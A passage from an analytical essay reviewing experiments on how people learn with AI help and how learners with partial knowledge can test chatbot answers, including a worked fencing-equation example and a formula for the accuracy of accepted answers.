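Lehmann and colleagues distinguish between using AI as a substitute for learning activities, such as having it solve the exercises, and using it as a complement, such as asking it for explanations. Two laboratory experiments on learning to program showed no overall effect of access to AI. Students who used it as a substitute covered more topics but understood each one less well, while those who used it as a complement understood topics better but covered no more of them. Access to AI also helped students with more prior knowledge and harmed those with less,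 widening the gap between them.

The researchers had not planned the analyses behind these findings in advance. Students also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in understanding the subject anyway. In a field study of 113 graduate students, the researchers also compared homework code with ChatGPT's solutions to the same questions. They used ChatGPT outages to separate cause from coincidence and found that handing in AI-like code reduced later learning. This method detects copied solutions but not students who asked for an explanation and then wrote their own.

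Asking for an explanation may not help much by itself. Asher and colleagues recruited 400 adults who couldn't set up a simple equation about fencing. After each of three practice problems, one group saw only the correct equation, a second also saw a general explanation, and a third also saw an AI's explanation of their particular mistake. A fourth group worked with an AI tutor that asked questions until they found the answer or ran out of attempts.

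People who received explanations or tutoring rated the feedback as clearly more effective than people who saw only the answer did, but they didn't score reliably higher on the test afterwards. A small benefit is still possible. Personalized explanations were no better than general ones. So a learner's feeling that an explanation helped is poor evidence that she learned from it.

The tutor's questions did help. Participants who were asked them corrected 64% of their mistakes. On later problems like those they had practised, they scored nine percentage points higher than the two groups given explanations, but they had no advantage on other problems. The tutoring took about 13 minutes and the explanations took seven. Spending the extra six minutes on more practice might have worked as well, but no group did this.

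People sometimes learn even when AI feedback is wrong. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners 12 maths problems with AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or with no feedback. All took the same test before and after the lesson. Learners whose feedback was always right improved more than those who got none, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Those given only wrong feedback were also more confused and took longer. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that they noticed the errors and so thought harder about the problems.

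If that is right, the benefit came from the effort of checking. But the group with errors in half of its feedback showed no significant advantage over the group without feedback, and most chatbots are closer to that case than to being always wrong. Constant errors give people good reason to doubt everything, but when errors are occasional, they have to decide each time whether to check. Learners who already knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback. Newcomers to statistics missed most of a chatbot's occasional errors and did much worse on the practice problems.

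But people can also learn from AI without checking it. The software company's assistant sometimes stopped working, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to see what agents had learned. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely handled chats faster during outages than they had before getting the assistant, but those who had often ignored it did not. The agents probably learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer responded. This evidence is weak because the outages were rare and the agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, but it suggests that a beginner can learn from unchecked advice if its results are soon visible.

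### People who can test what they could not produce

Some people between newcomer and expert can't work out an explanation alone but can test one. In one of the fencing problems, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides $x$ and $y$, and one side has a ten-foot gate that needs no fence. Suppose a chatbot gives the equation $2x + 2y + 10 = 500$. Someone who can't set up the equation can still draw a yard of 100 by 155 feet. Its perimeter is 510 feet, so with the gate it needs exactly 500 feet of fencing. Putting 100 and 155 into the chatbot's equation gives 520 instead of 500, so the equation is wrong and should subtract the 10 rather than add it.

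One example can expose a mistake, but it doesn't usually prove an answer right. Two examples are enough here because the correct equation describes a straight line, and only one straight line passes through two given points. If a straight-line equation that fits the first example also fits a yard of 50 by 205 feet, it must be correct. To check this, the person only needs to know how to measure the fence around a particular yard, which takes much less knowledge than turning the problem into algebra.

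People can also test a program by running it. A biologist who can't write code can ask for a script that counts the species in her spreadsheet and try it on ten rows she has counted by hand. This checks only the cases she tries, so the script may still fail on row 900, where someone has misspelled a name.

People can also recognise a fact they can't recall. Someone who learned French at school may not remember the word for "squirrel" but know at once that "écureuil" is right. Recognition works best for a single fact they once knew well. It is riskier with explanations, because a wrong one can sound like something they half remember.

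One participant in the medical experiment tested the model's suggestions another way, by holding back some information about the case and later checking the suggested conditions against it. A patient could do the same by asking what other symptoms a suggested illness usually causes and comparing them with her own. Many illnesses share symptoms, so a match would prove little, but a clear mismatch would be a reason to doubt the suggestion or see a doctor.

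A person who can test answers can also reject one and ask for another, so she doesn't need to repair it herself. If each new answer is right with probability $a$, independently of the last, the share of the answers she finally accepts that are right is

$$\frac{a(1-f)}{a(1-f) + (1-a)(1-c)}$$

where $c$ is her catch rate and $f$ her false alarm rate. Her chance of producing the answer alone doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose she uses a system that is right half the time, catches 90% of its wrong answers and rejects 5% of its correct ones. She then ends up with a correct answer about 90% of the time, after testing 1.9 answers on average. The newcomer who catches only 15% ends up with a correct answer just 53% of the time, however often he asks.

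Real systems often repeat the same mistake, so the second answer may be no better than the first. She would then reject that one too and leave the question open, which is still better than believing a wrong answer.

These people are a counterexample to premise 3. A defender of the conclusion could correctly reply that anyone who can test an explanation already knows something about the subject, but this reduces the conclusion to the much weaker claim that people need to know enough to test the explanation. Depending on the explanation, that could require a medical degree or only the ability to measure a fence.

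### Why prior knowledge can help or hurt

Prior knowledge affects the gain from AI in three ways, which helps explain why studies disagree about who benefits. People who know little have the most room to improve, which favours newcomers. But they also catch fewer errors and may leave important facts out of their questions, and both of these effects favour experts. The first effect was stronger among the support agents, but among the Kenyan business owners a poor choice of advice seems to have outweighed it.

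Which effect is larger depends mainly on the AI's accuracy and on how easily people can test its answers. If the AI is right more often than the user, she can gain without checking, as the non-tutors did. If it isn't, or if she doesn't know whether it is, her gain depends on whether she can test its answers. The general model also predicts that good checkers gain most when an AI makes many errors. As systems improve, being able to catch errors should matter less for simple questions, but describing the problem fully should matter as much as before.

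How accurate an AI needs to be depends on the stakes. One that is right 80% of the time may be good enough for judging a tutor's praise, but not for deciding whether a sudden headache needs an ambulance. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so the evidence that they matter comes from the model, not from observing who gained.
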